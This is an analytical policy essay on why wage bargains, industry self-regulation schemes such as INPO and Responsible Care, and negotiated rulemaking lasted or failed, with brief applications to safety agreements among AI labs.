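Ireland struck a national wage bargain in 1987, when unemployment was around 17 percent and public debt was larger than the economy. Unions accepted wage rises of about 2.5 percent a year for three years, and the government promised to cut income tax. For a worker who earns 100 and pays 30 in tax, a 2.5 percent rise and a cut in the tax rate to 28 percent would increase take-home pay by 5.4 percent, from 70 to 73.8. Her employer would pay 2.5 of the extra 3.8, and the state would give up the other 1.3 in tax. Without the tax cut,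 her employer would have to raise her wage by 5.4 percent to give her the same take-home pay.

Six more programmes followed, and they grew to cover housing, childcare and much else. While the economy boomed, everyone could gain. But the state was paying partly with revenue from a property bubble, and tax receipts fell by about 30 percent between 2007 and 2009. In 2009 the government imposed a levy on public employees' pay. Talks on unpaid leave as an alternative to pay cuts collapsed in December, and the government then cut public pay by law, mostly by 5 to 15 percent. The main employers' body withdrew from the private sector pay agreement the same month.

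The unions had no one to appeal to, because the government that broke the terms also wrote the law. They were also weak in the private sector. Many foreign companies did not recognise unions, and by then only about a third of Irish employees belonged to one. In a narrower 2010 deal for public employees, the government promised no further pay cuts in exchange for reforms and industrial peace.

### Is middling organisation the worst?

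In 1988, the economists Lars Calmfors and John Driffill asked which systems of wage bargaining served whole economies best. They ranked 17 rich countries by how centralised their bargaining was, meaning how closely unions cooperated with one another, and employers with one another, in setting pay. Austria, Norway and Sweden ranked highest, and Switzerland, the United States and Canada ranked lowest. They compared three groups of these countries over 1963–73 and 1974–85. Boston (1988), in *The state, wage-fixing and labour market reform*, reports that they used eight indicators, including unemployment, the share of people in work, and a "misery index" that adds inflation to unemployment. The most and least centralised groups both did better than the middle group.

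Their explanation concerns who pays for a wage increase. Suppose an economy has 50 equal industries and wages are the only cost. If a single firm raises pay and prices by 10 percent, its customers go to its rivals, so its workers have reason to limit their demands. If a whole industry does so, customers can't switch to a rival. The industry's product is only 2 percent of what its workers buy, so their cost of living rises by 0.2 percent and they are almost 10 percent better off. Everyone else is slightly worse off. A national union would foresee that if all 50 industries did the same, prices would rise by 10 percent and no worker would gain.

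*Centralisation of Wage Bargaining and Macroeconomic Performance* (Calmfors 1993) later listed further costs that a wage increase can impose on others, such as the taxes that pay for unemployment benefits. It also pointed out that foreign competition flattens the hump, because an industry that raises its prices loses customers to importers.

The political scientist Francis Castles's unemployment rankings, which Boston reprints, allow a rough check. The table gives each group's average rank among 18 countries, with lower numbers meaning lower unemployment.

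| Group | 1960–73 | 1974–79 | 1980–84 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centralised (Austria, Norway, Sweden, Denmark, Finland) | 8.4 | 7.0 | 6.2 |
| Intermediate (Germany, Netherlands, Belgium, New Zealand, Australia) | 6.4 | 9.0 | 11.2 |
| Decentralised (France, Britain, Italy, Japan, Switzerland, United States, Canada) | 10.1 | 10.3 | 9.0 |

The middle group did best before 1974 and worst only in the 1980s. Even the 1980s result depends on counting Japan and Switzerland as decentralised. The political economist David Soskice argued that they only look decentralised, because their employers coordinate pay informally. Without them, the decentralised group's average for 1980–84 is 12.2, slightly worse than the middle group's, and the hump disappears.

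Later research has mostly supported Soskice. In *The role of collective bargaining systems for labour market performance* (2019), a study for the OECD, the organisation of mainly rich countries, Denk, Garnero and colleagues concluded that subsequent work gave the hump little support. They compared 35 countries between 1980 and 2016. Where bargainers coordinated wages across industries, employment was higher, unemployment was lower and pay was less unequal than where each firm bargained alone. This held even when firms had considerable freedom to adjust the details. Centralised systems that left firms little freedom tended to have slower productivity growth when they covered many workers.

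Denk and colleagues warned against reading these results as cause and effect. Their estimate for fully decentralised systems is based on changes in only three countries, Ireland, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, all of which went through other upheavals in those years.

The hump still has defenders. Pastore and Shorman (2018), in *Calmfors and Driffill Revisited*, found it in data for 1993 to 2014. But because the usual measures of centralisation hardly vary over time, they relied mainly on union membership and the share of workers covered by agreements, which measure the reach of unions better than coordination. Driffill (2006), in *The Centralization of Wage Bargaining Revisited*, maintained that the prediction about coordinated or centralised bargaining had survived scrutiny. This prediction is the half of the hump that resembles the upturn in Wright's reverse-J curve.

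Good economic results do not guarantee workers a larger share of national income. Hancké (2013), in *Trade Unions, Central Banks and Wage Setting in the OECD*, found that since 1970 labour's share had fallen more in countries with strong unions and coordinated bargaining than in countries like Britain. Workers in the coordinated countries may have kept more jobs while a larger share of income went to profits.

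### Did employers want central bargaining?

The sociologist Walter Korpi held that unions forced employers into these bargains. If so, a bargain should weaken when the unions do. The political scientist Peter Swenson held that employers wanted the bargains, in which case a bargain should end when it no longer suits employers.

Swenson (1991) argued in *Bringing Capital Back In, or Social Democracy Reconsidered* that the dominant employers and unions in Denmark and Sweden formed a cross-class alliance. Swedish export firms resented the high wages that construction workers won through strikes, because those wages drew workers away and raised costs. The Swedish Employers' Confederation (SAF) used lockouts across several industries to push reluctant unions towards central control. In Swenson's account, business tolerated the Social Democrats because the system served it well.

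Korpi (2006), in *Power Resources and Employer-Centered Approaches in Explanations of Welfare States*, replied that, contrary to such arguments, employers' consent to a reform does not show that they wanted it. He distinguished between protagonists, who want a reform from the start; consenters, who accept it once strong opponents have closed off better options; and antagonists, who oppose it throughout. An employer who praises a reform in the last round of negotiations, or years afterwards, may only have consented to it. Korpi was writing mainly about welfare programmes, but the same caution applies to wage bargaining.

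The useful evidence shows what each side wanted before it knew what it could get. The LO minutes are good evidence because the speakers expected them to stay secret. They contradict Swenson's claim about export leadership, and they show that LO had its own reasons to centralise. Union leaders felt responsible for an economy their own party was governing. But the same records confirm that SAF was demanding central talks by January 1952. Bengtsson also used only union sources, which can't show what employers said among themselves.

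SAF's minutes partly fill that gap. In the 1920s SAF had regarded workers' participation in management as a step towards socialism. After the 1938 bargain it came to support consultation, and in 1952 it set up a council to finance research on the subject. Neither a fixed desire for cooperation nor a fixed fear of labour explains well why employers came to want something they had earlier feared.

The timing of the employers' exit supports Swenson's account. Swedish union membership was near its peak in 1983, when the engineering employers left, so a decline in union numbers cannot be the reason. Korpi's side can answer that employers had gained power because they could now move production abroad more easily. The German case fits Korpi's account much better, because employers there abandoned the agreement as labour's strength collapsed.

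The evidence suggests that Swedish employers wanted central bargaining as long as they had to deal with strong unions, which they had not chosen. Similarly, a state that took an AI lab's support for a national regulator as the lab's first preference would be surprised if the lab withdrew that support once it had better alternatives.

### Applying the five tests

The table judges each bargain by what the parties could see at the time.

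| Bargain | Both gain | Bind members | See breaches | Breaches cost more than they gain | Adjust terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swedish conflict rules, from 1938 | Yes | Yes, less so from 1969 | Yes | Yes, but less as the cap lost value | Yes |
| Swedish central wages, 1952–83 | Less and less for exporters | Less and less | Partly, because of drift | Rarely | Too slowly |
| Stinnes-Legien, 1918–24 | Only during the revolution | No | Yes | No | No |
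| Wassenaar, from 1982 | Yes | Mostly | Yes | Yes, through the threat of a law | Yes |
| Irish partnership, 1987–2009 | Until the crash | Unions yes, many firms outside | Yes | Not for the state | Yes, but not in the crash |

Both sides of a wage bargain can usually count wages and hours, so the ability to detect breaches explains little about why some bargains lasted and others collapsed. These cases are therefore of little help in predicting how a safety bargain would fare when a lab can hide a breach.

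Organisations' control over their members better distinguishes the bargains that lasted from those that collapsed. But even strong organisations lose that control when local managers and workers both want higher wages than the central agreement allows. Boston reports that central agreements accounted for about two thirds of Norwegian private sector wage growth in the 1970s, with the rest coming from wage drift, meaning local increases above the agreed rates. By the mid-1980s, the proportions had roughly reversed.

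Lasting bargains were also associated with two features that the tests only partly capture. First, they mostly set procedures and left the amounts to later rounds. Sweden's Basic Agreement, for example, never set a wage, and it outlived the system that set them. Second, industries coordinate pay while firms settle many of the details. Denk and colleagues' classification for 2015 puts Sweden, the Netherlands and present-day Germany in this group, and Ireland among the largely decentralised systems.

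The bargains that lasted were also backed by a threat that continued after the signing. In Sweden in 1938 and 1997, and in the Netherlands in 1982, unions and employers settled partly to stop the government from legislating, and a later government could always make that threat again. German employers signed because of a revolution that was over within months. In Ireland, the state mainly offered rewards, and it ran out of money. A safety bargain can't easily copy the Swedish and Dutch arrangement, because the state is one of the parties. The threat would have to come from a court or a legislature that has not signed.

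Five bargains in four countries cannot establish these patterns, and they are far from a random sample. Scholars write about Saltsjöbaden because it lasted and about Stinnes-Legien because the Weimar Republic failed. Lindgren remarked in *Explaining wage coordination* that researchers had often studied the effects of coordinated bargaining but had paid surprisingly little systematic attention to its origins. Boston names ten countries that negotiated voluntary wage deals in the 1970s, and observes that most state intervention in pay was short-lived and improvised. One of the ten was Ireland, whose national wage agreements of that decade had lapsed by 1982 and are little known abroad. A proper test would list every deal that unions, employers and governments signed in a given period, score each one as it stood at signing, and only then look up how long it lasted.

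## When does industry self-regulation change what firms do?

Swedish and Dutch employers settled with unions partly to keep their governments from legislating. Companies sometimes write rules for their own industry for the same reason, but they seldom do so unprompted. In a chapter for the US National Academies, Jennifer Nash observed that American trade associations had imposed environmental codes only in industries that citizens and officials distrusted or thought inherently unsafe.

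### Doing just enough to prevent a law

Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000) argue in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* that firms can prevent a law by restraining themselves before the public campaigns for one. To win the law, people would have to learn about the problem, join groups and lobby against the industry. If firms restrain themselves enough, the campaign is no longer worth the time and money.

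As an invented example, suppose that cutting pollution by *a* units is worth 20*a* − *a*² to the public and costs the industry *a*². A law would require a cut of 5 units, which maximizes the combined gain. The public values that cut at 75 and campaigning for the law would cost it 24, so if firms do nothing, the public will campaign and gain 51.

Now suppose firms first make a voluntary cut of 3, which is worth 51 to the public. Campaigning for the other 2 units would bring the public 24 in extra benefits and cost it 24, so it has no reason to campaign. The industry pays 9 instead of the 25 that the law would have cost.

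Any cut between 3 and 5 suits both sides at least as well as a law. This is Fearon's bargaining range again, created here by the cost of campaigning. But firms move first, so they choose a cut of 3, which is the cheapest for them. The public clearly gains only if firms cut more than that, perhaps because they are unsure how large a cut would prevent a campaign. At a cut of 4, for example, the public gets 64 and the industry pays 16.

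How much firms restrain themselves also depends on how easily the public can organise. If a campaign cost 11, firms would have to cut by 4 to prevent it. If it cost 39, a cut of 2 would be enough, and if it cost 75, firms would not need to cut at all.

Data on American toxic emissions fit this prediction. Maxwell and colleagues measured the threat of regulation by membership in conservation groups, and found that firms cut their emissions more where membership had grown. This evidence is suggestive, but residents of places where many people join such groups may also put pressure on factories in other ways.

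However, a voluntary scheme does not prove that firms faced a strong threat. Lyon (2000), in *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, argued that governments may offer firms publicity and technical help for meeting environmental goals because political opposition prevents them from passing a tax. In that case, the agreement is a weak substitute for the tax.

The example also assumes that the firms' restraint lasts. A factory that has installed cleaner equipment will probably keep it after the campaign ends, but a company that has only promised to be careful can change its mind once the threat has passed, and the public must then organise again.

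### Nuclear operators after Three Mile Island

After a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in March 1979, US nuclear utilities set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) that year to inspect one another's plants. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Rees judged INPO surprisingly successful. The title refers to the utilities' view that another serious accident at any plant could ruin them all.

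INPO sends teams of experienced people into each plant. Around 2011 it was inspecting 104 reactors at 66 sites every 24 months, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Spill panel seeks overhaul of safety culture, regulation*. It now has about 300 staff and 60 more on loan from the industry (Gallier 2026, *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth*). When inspectors find a serious gap, they record it and its causes and work with the plant until it is closed.

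INPO puts pressure on the utility chief executives who sit on its board. At a closed session each year, they see the industry's performers ranked from best to worst, according to Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power*. An executive near the bottom has to face colleagues who know that his plant could ruin theirs.

Some of the pressure is financial. The Price-Anderson Act requires the owners of every other reactor to contribute if an accident costs more than the plant's own insurance covers, now up to roughly $160 million per reactor. Insurers also use INPO's standards when they decide whether to cover a reactor and at what price. The nuclear commentator Devanney claims that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance. His blog is a partisan source, but every American utility with a nuclear plant belongs to INPO.

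INPO has the backing of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which can close a plant. Rees called the NRC the "regulatory gorilla in the closet". King and Lenox report in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) that INPO has twice shown the NRC its assessment of a plant, and that the NRC ordered a shutdown in one of those cases. The NRC also relies on INPO to accredit the training that federal rules require. Five-member panels make the accreditation decisions, and three of the five members must come from outside the utilities.

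Inspections can also save operators money. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho 2026) quotes an INPO executive who puts the cost of recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown at about $10 million. MIT researchers estimated in 1998 that INPO's work had led to fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full power.

No American reactor has had a comparable accident since 1979, but it is hard to know how much INPO contributed to that record. Every operator joined at about the same time, so there are no similar plants outside the scheme for comparison. The government also tightened its rules and enforcement after the accident, and The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* traces the industry's safety culture to the protest movements that had forced action on safety.

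In 2026 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) planned to reduce its inspections, and its chair, Ho Nieh, justified this partly by citing the strength of the industry's own safety culture. But if utilities take INPO, the industry's self-regulatory body, seriously because the NRC backs it, the success of self-regulation is a poor reason to weaken the NRC.

### The chemical industry's Responsible Care

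American chemical companies also feared for their collective reputation. In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 to 14 percent, and polls showed that most people did not distinguish between chemical companies. In 1989 the industry's main trade association made its Responsible Care programme a condition of membership.

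Its six codes contained more than 100 management practices but set no targets for results. Members had to show "ongoing reduction" of their waste but could choose how much to reduce and how. They also graded their own progress. The association could expel members but never expelled one for failing to comply, and a board member described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist".

King and Lenox tested the programme's effect using data on 3,606 plants from 1987 to 1996. They weighted emissions by toxicity and compared each plant with others of similar size in the same line of business. Companies that joined were already dirtier than average, and after joining they improved no faster than other firms, or more slowly in some versions of the analysis. The whole industry cut its toxic emissions by almost half over the decade, so a member could truthfully advertise large reductions that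 it would probably have made anyway.

Members and non-members are hard to compare because firms choose whether to join. Members might, for example, have had older plants that were harder to clean up. In *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) therefore looked for reasons to join that had nothing to do with the plant they were studying. An earlier version of the paper gives the example of Dow Chemical. Political pressure on a Dow plant in New Jersey might lead the company to join, which would bring its Louisiana plants into the programme without directly changing how much they polluted. Using data on 3,278 plants up to 2001, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent. The average plant was reducing its pollution by about 4 percent a year, so this would undo roughly four years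 of progress.

The same two economists, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, found a much better result for accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (2013) estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants each year, a 69.3 percent reduction. A simpler method, matching members with similar non-members, gave a reduction of only 0.66, or about 15 percent from the same baseline. The size of the effect is very uncertain, but both estimates are favourable.

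One plausible explanation is that an explosion destroys a firm's own equipment and makes the news, whereas most of the harm from routine emissions falls on the neighbours, who may not notice it. Shared advice helps a firm do what already serves its interests, but does much less to make it spend money for other people's benefit.

From 2005, the association tried to fix the lack of outside checks by requiring members to get certified by independent auditors. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, found no discernible effect of certification on emissions at 821 plants. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found no significant effect on accidents either.

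The auditors checked whether a company had a system for setting and reviewing its goals, and even a company with modest goals could have an excellent system. The programme also had less left to add, because government rules covered 75 percent of Responsible Care's original activities by 2002, up from 13 percent in 1988, according to a 2013 draft of the emissions study.

### Who joins, and who follows through

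Firms that perform badly have reason to join a lax scheme. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, calls this adverse selection. Suppose a scheme's label is worth 10 to a dirty firm, which needs protection from criticism, and 4 to a clean one. Meeting the standard would cost the dirty firm 12 and the clean firm 3. If nobody checks, the dirty firm joins and ignores the standard. Once the public learns that dirty firms are members, the label may lose so much value that the clean firm leaves.

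With effective checks, the dirty firm would instead have to spend 12 to gain 10, so it stays out and keeps polluting. A strict voluntary scheme can therefore have members that behave well and still miss the firms that most need to change. INPO largely avoids this problem because a utility cannot easily run a reactor without being a member.

Lenox and Nash compared four trade associations' programmes in 2003, and their evidence suggested that explicit sanctions, such as a real risk of expulsion, help keep out firms that only want the label. This problem did not get steadily worse in Responsible Care, where King and Lenox found no sign that dirty firms were rushing to join after 1990 or that clean ones were leaving.

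Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied American factories subject to the Clean Air Act, some of which had promised to find and report their own violations. Factories were more likely to keep that promise when regulators watched them and their competitors closely. They were less likely to keep it if they had made it under an explicit threat of penalties. Factories with poor compliance records were the least likely to keep it.

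These results refine the idea that self-regulation needs a legal threat. Close inspection of the whole industry seems to help, but a company that is threatened individually may make a promise only to end the threat. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation cannot replace enforcement that deters.

Whether self-regulation works also depends on what else the organisation in charge does. The chemical association began as a defence against harmful regulation, and King and Lenox point out that a trade association can protect its members by improving the industry's image instead of its conduct. Similarly, in offshore drilling, the American Petroleum Institute wrote safety standards but also spent years opposing a rule that would have required every operator to have a complete safety management system, according to the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore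 Drilling. The government imposed the rule only after the 2010 blowout that killed 11 workers. INPO, by contrast, stays out of policymaking.

### The European carmakers' promise

In the 1990s the European Union wanted new cars to emit no more than 120 grams of carbon dioxide per kilometre on average. The European carmakers' association offered to reach an average of 140 grams by 2008, a cut of about a quarter from 1995. The European Commission accepted the offer in 1998 and said it would consider legislation if the carmakers fell short. As Maxwell and colleagues' model predicts, the industry offered less than officials wanted but enough to postpone a law.

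The pledge set an average for the whole association but no targets for individual companies. If a carmaker with a tenth of the sales had cut its own average by 10 grams, it would have paid the full cost and lowered the industry's average by only 1 gram. It might also have lost customers, because many buyers wanted larger and more powerful cars.

Emissions fell, but in February 2007 the Commission concluded that the industry would miss the target and announced that it would propose a law. New cars averaged about 154 grams in 2008, roughly 17 percent less than in 1995.

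The 2009 regulation set a target of 130 grams, phased in by 2015, and gave each manufacturer its own limit based on the weight of its cars. A company 3 grams over its limit owed €45 for each car it sold, and one 10 grams over owed €710. The industry's average reached 127 grams in 2013, two years early.

Some of that success appeared only in laboratory tests. Manufacturers could run the official tests under favourable conditions, and the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, estimated that real emissions exceeded official ones by 9 percent in 2001 and by about 42 percent in 2015. The official average fell from about 170 grams to 120 over those years, a drop of 30 percent. Adjusted for the gap, the average fell from about 185 grams to 170, or 8 percent. The law gave firms a much stronger reason to lower their official emissions, and it exposed how poorly the tests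 measured real ones.

### Two agreements for Bangladesh's garment factories

On 24 April 2013 the Rana Plaza building near Dhaka collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people, most of them garment workers. Auditors had visited factories in the building on behalf of foreign clothing brands but had not assessed its structure. Within weeks many brands, mainly European, had signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh with two global union federations and their local affiliates. The Accord eventually included about 200 brands and covered roughly 1,600 factories.

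Independent engineers inspected the factories and published the results. Brands had to ensure that their suppliers could afford the repairs and stop buying from any that refused to make them. If a brand broke these terms, the unions could take it to arbitration and ask a court in its home country to enforce the award.

Walmart, Gap and other North American companies instead set up their own Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety, which covered about 700 factories. It also hired engineers, published findings and cut off suppliers. But no union signed it, so workers' representatives could not take a member company to arbitration.

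The Accord's enforcement clause worked in practice. In 2016 the two federations brought claims against two brands, whose names remained secret, for failing to get their suppliers' factories repaired. The tribunal in The Hague ruled in 2017 that it could hear the claims, and both brands settled. One agreed to pay $2.3 million, mostly towards repairs.

The binding agreement did not complete a larger share of repairs. Factories had fixed roughly 85 percent of the hazards found in the Accord's first inspections when its original term ended in 2018, while the Alliance reported 93 percent when it closed at the end of that year. The Alliance covered fewer factories, however, and labour groups complained in 2016 that it was calling factories "on track" that the Accord's reports listed as behind schedule. Both agreements still produced far more repairs than the brands' earlier audits had. Competition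 between them may have helped, since the Alliance's members had publicly rejected a stricter agreement and needed to show that theirs worked.

The Accord and the Alliance differed more in how long they lasted. The Alliance's company-run successor soon faced a court order that restricted its work in Bangladesh. The Accord also came under pressure from the courts and factory owners, and in 2020 it handed its inspections to a local council on which the owners have seats. But the brands and unions renewed their binding agreement in 2021 and 2023 and extended it to Pakistan.

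The Accord's most useful feature for safety bargains is that unions whose members worked in the buildings could enforce it. Neither the brands nor the Bangladeshi government could waive a breach on the unions' behalf.

### Applying the five tests

| Scheme | Both gain | Bind members | See breaches | Breaches cost more than they gain | Adjust terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INPO | Yes | Yes | Yes | Usually, through the regulator and insurers | Yes |
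| Responsible Care before 2005 | Firms yes, neighbours doubtful | No | Hardly | No | Yes |
| Carmakers' pledge | Yes, at first | No | Only for the average, and badly | No | Only by passing a law |
| Bangladesh Accord | Yes | Yes, by arbitration | Yes | Usually | Yes |
| Bangladesh Alliance | Yes | Partly | Mostly | Partly | Closed after its first term |

The visibility of breaches explained little about the wage bargains, because both sides could see them easily, but here it separates INPO and the Accord from Responsible Care. Seeing breaches was not enough with the carmakers, who missed their target even though the Commission published their progress every year. Andrew King later drew similar lessons from his research, writing in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that effective programmes have an outside threat, impartial evaluation and a forum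 for changing the rules.

The programs in the table are harder to compare than they appear. INPO, the Accord and Responsible Care all followed disasters that badly frightened their members, but the utilities and clothing brands had a simpler task than the chemical companies. It is easier to agree that a column is cracked or a valve is faulty than to agree on the right amount of pollution.

### Would one lab's accident hurt the others?

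Frontier labs share INPO's advantage of having few members to monitor. The five main American labs could watch one another more easily than 26 utilities could. It is much less certain that an accident at one lab would hurt the others, as a nuclear accident at one utility would hurt the rest.

Utilities in 1979 could not take one another's customers, since most had a regional monopoly and regulated prices, so another company's accident could only hurt them. But an AI lab's customers can switch to a rival, sometimes within days. Suppose an accident at one lab leads to new rules that cost a competitor $10 billion but also sends it $15 billion of business. The competitor is $5 billion better off, so it has no financial reason to help prevent the accident. A catastrophe that closed the whole industry would hurt every lab, so labs share an interest in preventing the worst accidents. They have a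 much weaker interest in helping each other avoid smaller accidents, the kind from which INPO has learned a great deal.

The American government's conduct in 2026 probably weakened the shared interest further. OpenAI signed a deal with the Pentagon just as the government was excluding Anthropic. Labs that see the state punish one company at a time may conclude that they can benefit when a rival is punished.

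A state could create a shared interest by law, as the Price-Anderson Act did. Suppose each of five labs had to contribute up to $4 billion if another lab caused damage beyond its own insurance. If a careless lab had a 2 percent chance of such an accident each year, each of the other four would face an expected cost of up to $80 million a year. They would have good reason to pay for inspections and to demand that the careless lab accept them. This is an inference from the nuclear case. Even if it holds, the pool would cover only a small part of the damage from a catastrophe, and established labs might use the inspections to keep newcomers out.

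The new companies designing reactors may be a better guide to how AI labs would behave than the old utilities are. Silicon Valley entrepreneurs started many of them, they compete for investors, and they guard their designs. Labs have at least as much to hide from each other. Camacho found that only one of nine companies in a federal pilot programme for new reactors had joined INPO's programme for suppliers. Some of the others said they might join later, and most have never run a reactor, so it is too early to say they have refused. But INPO has had to negotiate confidentiality agreements before some reactor developers would talk to it, even though a nuclear accident would damage all of them.

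Labs also lack a regulator like the NRC, which licenses every reactor and can order one to shut down for safety reasons under rules all operators know. Most of the labs' voluntary commitments depend on reputation, as Responsible Care did. A lab that wanted a code as forceful as INPO's would therefore also have to want a stronger regulator.

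## Do rules negotiated with industry hold up better?

Companies that accept a regulator usually want a say in what it requires. In the United States, a federal agency can ask the businesses it regulates, their critics and other affected groups to draft a rule together before it proposes one. Congress set out a procedure for this in the Negotiated Rulemaking Act of 1990.

### How an agency negotiates a rule

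In ordinary rulemaking, an agency publishes a proposal, invites written comments and then issues a final rule, which anyone it harms can challenge in court. Groups that expect a lawsuit have reason to take extreme positions and submit all the evidence that might help them later. In a 1982 article, *Negotiating Regulations*, the lawyer Philip Harter argued that they would do better to meet and bargain over what they actually wanted. He expected this to save time and money and reduce lawsuits, though he predicted that some parties would still sue.

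The agency first has to decide whether a rule is suitable for negotiation. Under the 1990 text published by the U.S. House of Representatives, it considers whether it can assemble a balanced committee that will negotiate in good faith and probably agree within a fixed time. It may hire a neutral convener to identify the affected interests. It then announces its plans, and anyone the rule would significantly affect can apply for a seat. Committees usually have 15 to 25 members and meet in public. Consensus means unanimity, unless the members unanimously choose a looser definition.

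A single member can therefore block a consensus, but the agency can still write the rule itself. If the committee agrees, the agency normally publishes the text as its proposal and invites comments as usual. But according to ACUS's *Negotiated Rulemaking Act*, a guide from the federal body that studies administrative procedure, the law doesn't require an agency to publish a rule that a committee proposes. Courts also give a negotiated rule no extra deference.

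In a 1996 case, companies that service student loans complained that the Department of Education had broken a promise to follow any consensus reached in negotiations. Judge Richard Posner held that the Act did not make such a promise enforceable, and he doubted that an agency should make one. Under this ruling, the state is not bound to adopt the rule it negotiated, even if it promised to.

Negotiators can still find terms that an agency would miss. In 1991 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed that a coal plant near the Grand Canyon cut its sulphur emissions by 70 percent, measured over 30-day periods. Environmental groups wanted 90 percent, measured every three hours. In talks held outside the Act's procedures, the plant's owners and the groups agreed on 90 percent averaged over a year, which let the owners make up for a week of high emissions later. Irrigation districts that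 bought the plant's electricity had not joined the talks, and they sued because they expected higher bills. They lost, but the dispute lasted until a year and a half after EPA issued the rule.

### Did negotiation save time?

*Assessing Consensus* (Coglianese, 1997) compared the record of negotiated rulemaking with its promises. Of the 47,603 final rules that agencies issued from 1983 through 1996, only 35 were negotiated. These took anywhere from 179 days, for a rule on Chicago drawbridges, to almost seven years, for a rule on protecting farmworkers from pesticides. One party walked out of the talks on the farmworker rule.

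Supporters of negotiated rulemaking had relied on a study by Cornelius Kerwin and Scott Furlong, which found that four negotiated EPA rules took about eleven months less than the agency's other substantial rules. Coglianese examined all twelve negotiated rules that EPA had finished.

| EPA rules | Average days to complete |
|---|---|
| Substantial rules in Kerwin and Furlong's study | 1,108 |
| The four negotiated rules in that study | 778 |
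| All twelve completed negotiated rules | 1,013 |
| The same twelve without the farmworker rule | 876 |
| The twelve plus three unfinished ones, as if completed at the end of 1996 | 1,129 |

In 2000 Harter replied that Coglianese had used the wrong start and end dates and had counted an abandoned negotiation as a completed one. He calculated that, with those corrections, negotiation cut rulemaking time by about 32 percent. Such choices matter a lot in so small a sample. As the table shows, leaving out one rule lowers the average by 137 days.

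An agency that wants to know how long a successful negotiation takes should leave out the failures, but one deciding whether to negotiate should include them, because it can't know in advance which talks will collapse. Coglianese also measured from when an agency announced its plan to negotiate, which left out months of preparation. This made negotiation look more than four months shorter for the four rules in the earlier study.

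### Did it prevent lawsuits?

Challengers took six of EPA's twelve negotiated rules to court, a higher rate than for EPA's rules overall. Court records showed 411 cases against 1,568 rules between 1987 and 1991, or 26 percent. The rate was 35 percent for significant rules under two major statutes, which are more like the ones EPA chose to negotiate. Officials and scholars had long put the share of EPA rules challenged in court at 80 percent, but Coglianese traced that figure to speeches by a former head of the agency and found no analysis behind it.

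Twelve rules are too few to show that negotiation causes lawsuits. If each had a 35 percent chance of being challenged, six or more would be challenged about 21 percent of the time by chance. But these results are also evidence against the supporters' claim. A White House review had put the rate for negotiated rules at 20 percent, and at that rate six or more challenges would occur only about 2 percent of the time.

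Harter replied that none of the lawsuits challenged a rule that EPA had issued exactly as the committee agreed to it. If he was right, the lawsuits arose because EPA changed the terms or because the committee had never negotiated the disputed parts. Some of the cases fit this explanation. A water suppliers' association, for example, sued over a monitoring procedure that it said had not been in the proposal.

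Other cases fit less well. An asbestos industry group signed a limited agreement on rules for schools, then challenged the rule because it did not define a safe level of exposure. Furniture makers, their suppliers and environmental groups agreed on a list of chemicals "of potential concern", and three chemical trade associations that had not taken part sued over the list. In the talks on leaks from chemical equipment, an EPA official noticed that the industry was overlooking an issue with compressors. The industry later sued, then raised the issue and won a change.

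Coglianese (2001), in *Assessing the Advocacy of Negotiated Rulemaking*, answered that Harter had disregarded basic standards of empirical research and had no credible evidence that negotiated rules were better. Coglianese has the stronger case on lawsuits, because a company deciding whether to negotiate cares whether the final rule will survive. It gains little from an intact consensus if the agency can depart from it or outsiders can challenge it. Carey (2021), in *Negotiated Rulemaking*, still told Congress that a rule based on consensus may be less likely to end up in court.

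A lawsuit does not necessarily mean that cooperation has failed, however. Judges decided only 29 percent of the challenges to EPA rules filed in the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., between 1979 and 1990. The parties dropped almost half. Companies often sue just to keep their options open while they keep talking to the agency.

### What the participants thought

Kerwin and the political scientist Laura Langbein instead studied how participants felt about the process. They interviewed more than 100 people who took part in eight EPA negotiations, and later asked participants in six ordinary rulemakings the same questions. *Regulatory Negotiation and the Legitimacy Benefit* (Freeman and Langbein, 2000) gives the fullest account of the results.

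The largest difference was in learning. Sixty-two percent of the negotiators mentioned learning about technical matters, the issues or other parties' positions, compared with 17 percent of participants in ordinary rulemaking. None of the negotiators reported learning nothing, while nearly a fifth of the others did. Negotiators also rated both the process and the final rule more highly, even after allowing for how much the rule benefited their own organisation. Freeman and Langbein called this greater acceptance among participants a legitimacy benefit and considered it more important than saving time.

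This is good evidence that talks help opponents understand each other, but weaker evidence about the public, who did not take part. The sample also leaned towards successful talks, since Kerwin and Langbein dropped the farmworker negotiation and only six of their 101 first-phase interviews concerned talks that had failed.

Large businesses that took part in negotiated rulemaking spent an average of $432,000 on research and information, while environmental groups reported using half of their available resources on a single negotiation. Forty-one percent of environmental participants thought they had little or no influence, compared with 8 percent of those from general business. Freeman and Langbein point out that ordinary rulemaking showed the same gap. But Langbein later found, in *Responsive bureaus, equity, and regulatory negotiation* (2002), that negotiated rules might produce more unequal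 outcomes.

### The 2009 deal on car emissions

In May 2009, ten carmakers, California and the Obama administration settled a long fight over greenhouse gases from cars. They did not use the Negotiated Rulemaking Act of 1990, and no public committee met. Mary Nichols, who led California's air regulator, later said the negotiators had put nothing in writing. Jody Freeman, who had written in favour of negotiated rules, worked on the deal in the White House.

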